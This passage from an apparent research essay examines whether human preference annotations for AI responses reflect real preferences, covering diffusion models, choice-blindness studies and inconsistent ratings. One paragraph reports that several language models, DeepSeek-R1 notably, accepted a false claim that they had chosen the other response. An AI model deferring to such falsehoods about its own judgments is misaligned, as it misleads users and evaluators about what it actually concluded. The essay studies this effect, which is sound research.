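The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of a·v. The second has its maximum, a²/4, when the options are equal. Decisions take 9% less time than when the options are equal if the gap is 1.1, where the judge chooses the better option 75% of the time, and 52% less time if the gap is 4.

If a judge who is right 75% of the time becomes more cautious and doubles the distance between the decision boundaries, accuracy rises to 90% and decisions take 3.2 times as long. If the options are equal, the same change makes decisions take four times as long, and the choices still split evenly. Asking annotators to take more care should therefore produce clearer majorities on pairs where they had missed a difference, but not on pairs that are equal in value.

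Slow decisions near equality, however, don't distinguish the two views. In *Comparing perceptual and preferential decision making*, Dutilh and Rieskamp (2015) showed 43 people the same pictures in two tasks. Each picture had 100 black and white dots, of which 40, 45, 50, 55 or 60 were white. In the perceptual task, participants decided which color was more common. In the preferential task, each picture represented an urn of marbles, and participants chose between drawing from it and drawing from an urn with 50 marbles of each color. They won money for a white marble and lost money for a black one.

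In both tasks, people took longer as the number of white dots approached 50, but the effect was stronger in the perceptual task. They also chose more consistently in that task and took slightly longer overall. In Dutilh and Rieskamp's best model, these differences came from faster accumulation of evidence and greater caution in the perceptual task.

These differences may come from the rewards rather than from a difference between perception and preference. In the perceptual task, each correct answer earned a chance to win half a Swiss franc and each mistake a chance to lose the same amount, a difference of one franc. In the preferential task at equal stakes, an urn with 60 white marbles was worth only 0.10 francs more on average than the 50–50 urn. Participants thus had ten times as much financial incentive to answer the perceptual question correctly as to choose the better urn.

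The preferential task was also partly perceptual, since choosing the better urn required estimating the number of white dots. Comparing rounds with different stakes better shows how people trade one kind of value against another. When the stakes on the pictured urn were three or five times those on the 50–50 urn, participants had to weigh the chance of winning against the amount at risk. Tripling the stakes moved their point of indifference, so they chose the pictured urn less often, but there was no clear sign that it made their choices noisier. The stakes always increased in the same order, though, so practice may have hidden an increase in noise.

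The diffusion model fits both perception and preference well enough to be useful for measurement. *Measuring utility with diffusion models*, by Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues, uses it with people's choices and decision times to estimate how much they value options. But a shared pattern doesn't show that preference is a form of perception. Chen and Rahnev make a similar point about supposed signs of perception in the title of their paper, *Signatures proposed to index perceptual effects emerge in a purely cognitive task*.

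Noise is only one possible reason an annotator might pick different winners when judging the same pair twice. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, traced deliberate randomization to indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences. An annotator who deliberately alternates between two equally good responses could look the same in the data as one who keeps misjudging a small difference.

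### When annotators don't notice a swapped choice

Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for when people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for the option they rejected. In the original experiments, which used photographs of faces, people noticed only 13% of swaps at the time. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same manipulation on annotators of AI responses.

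Fifty annotators each judged 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After half of these choices, the annotator saw a page with their selected response and a request to justify it. For four of the 20 pairs, the page showed the rejected response as their selection. Annotators said something was wrong in 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected.

The justifications suggest that many annotators still remembered something about their original choice. In 69 of the 200 cases, the reasons matched the response the annotator had chosen, not the one shown. In 42 cases they matched the swapped-in response, and in 71 they were too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it". Only the annotators in those 42 cases clearly accepted the replacement, and even they may have had a preference when they first chose.

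An annotator with a firm preference could miss a swap for other reasons. The page appeared less than a second after the choice, but it showed only one of the two responses the annotator had just read, so someone who skimmed it might not have realized which one it was. Others may have noticed the swap but not wanted to complain. Nine annotators who had not objected to any swap during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. The coding also counted a swap as undetected if the annotator criticized the response without saying that it was the wrong one.

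The study did not measure how strongly annotators preferred one response over the other, so it cannot show whether indifference explains the missed swaps. If annotators missed swaps mainly on near-ties, indifference would be a plausible explanation. But they missed 91% of the swaps, so they must have missed many on clear pairs too, unless almost every pair was a near-tie. They agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, which could mean that many pairs were close or that the annotators were careless.

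Wu also tested 15 language models by calmly and falsely telling them that they had chosen the other response. When the models could still read their own reasoning, nine of them accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials. When they gave only a choice without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The pairs were the same, so the increase probably shows how much this model relied on its written reasons. Wu reports that models accepted the false statement more often when their preference was weak. But the study classified a preference as weak whenever it disagreed with the human label, and a model can strongly disagree with a label.

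### Ratings without settled preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations don't record preferences. They distinguish non-attitudes, which are answers from people with no opinion, from constructed preferences, which people form while answering, based on whatever comes to mind. Someone asked about the egg responses might prefer the peeling tip after recently struggling with an eggshell, and the fuller instruction on another day.

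Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence comes from ratings of single responses, not comparisons of two. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1 to 100, they found 44 cases where the same annotator had scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. One annotator rated a simple reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

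The 44 cases were selected because their ratings were inconsistent, so they can't show how common the problem is. The classification also relied on the content of the conversation. The ratings of the greeting were classified as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little reason to have an opinion, but there was no separate test of whether the annotator had one.

Inconsistent ratings can hide a consistent preference. Suppose an annotator rates a friendly greeting 50 and a rude one 20 on Monday, then rates them 90 and 60 on Friday. Both ratings rose by 40 points, but the annotator prefers the friendly greeting by the same amount on both days. Asked to compare the two greetings directly, the annotator would have chosen the friendly one each time.

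A second analysis used PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful different prompts were. When two prompts made the same request in different words, 70.8% of annotators' paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently. This is evidence that wording influences some ratings, but the annotators were rating prompts rather than choosing between responses.

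Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as an explanation for their results, because the inconsistencies varied with wording and content and persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Less consistent annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues take the direction of this difference as a sign that the inconsistency is not ordinary noise. But inattention could also lower the ratings. If attentive annotators rate a dangerous prompt 90, careless clicks spread over the whole scale will average about 50. Whether inattention had this effect here depends on how many of the prompts were clearly harmful.

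Both studies give developers a good reason to check whether annotators' answers are stable. Neither shows that the annotators were indifferent between two responses.

### Tests for pairs of model responses

Wu left repeated judgments of the same pair to future work, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used preference datasets rarely contain them. The experiments with small improvements used careers, drinks and other everyday choices, and those with paid delays used lotteries, gift cards and other goods. None of these experiments used model responses.

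Repeating a forced choice would require a large sample. Suppose annotators who report a tie would still choose one response 62% of the time, which was Peirce's success rate when guessing. Two choices by the same annotator would then match 53% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. By Lee's rule of thumb, detecting that difference would take about 3,200 tied pairs, each judged twice. The annotators would also have to forget their first answers.

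In the summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed much more often after taking time to discuss their choices, which suggests that they had missed real differences in some pairs. A cleaner test of the effect of extra time would randomly assign it to some annotators and have everyone work alone, so that nobody could defer to a colleague.

For the small-improvement test, researchers would need to make two noticeable corrections to one response in each tied pair. They would choose that response at random so that a lean towards either response cancels out. Annotators should first say whether they have a preference, then pick a winner even if they have none. The table shows what the main explanations predict for pairs that initially tie.

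| Explanation | After two noticed corrections | With more time and no corrections |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold of perception | The tie breaks | A consistent winner emerges |
| Noise that is greater for dissimilar responses | The tie may survive, but forced choices shift towards the corrected response | A consistent winner emerges |
| Equal value | The tie breaks if annotators compare precisely | The tie remains |
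| Strict incomparability | The tie may survive, with little shift in forced choices | The tie remains |
| No settled preference | The result varies with wording and context | Annotators may form a preference, but not the same one each time |

Rough equality and parity would be harder to separate from noise, because a large enough correction breaks the tie in all three cases. Giving annotators more time is a more informative test here, since Parfit's imprecision would remain however carefully they read the two responses.
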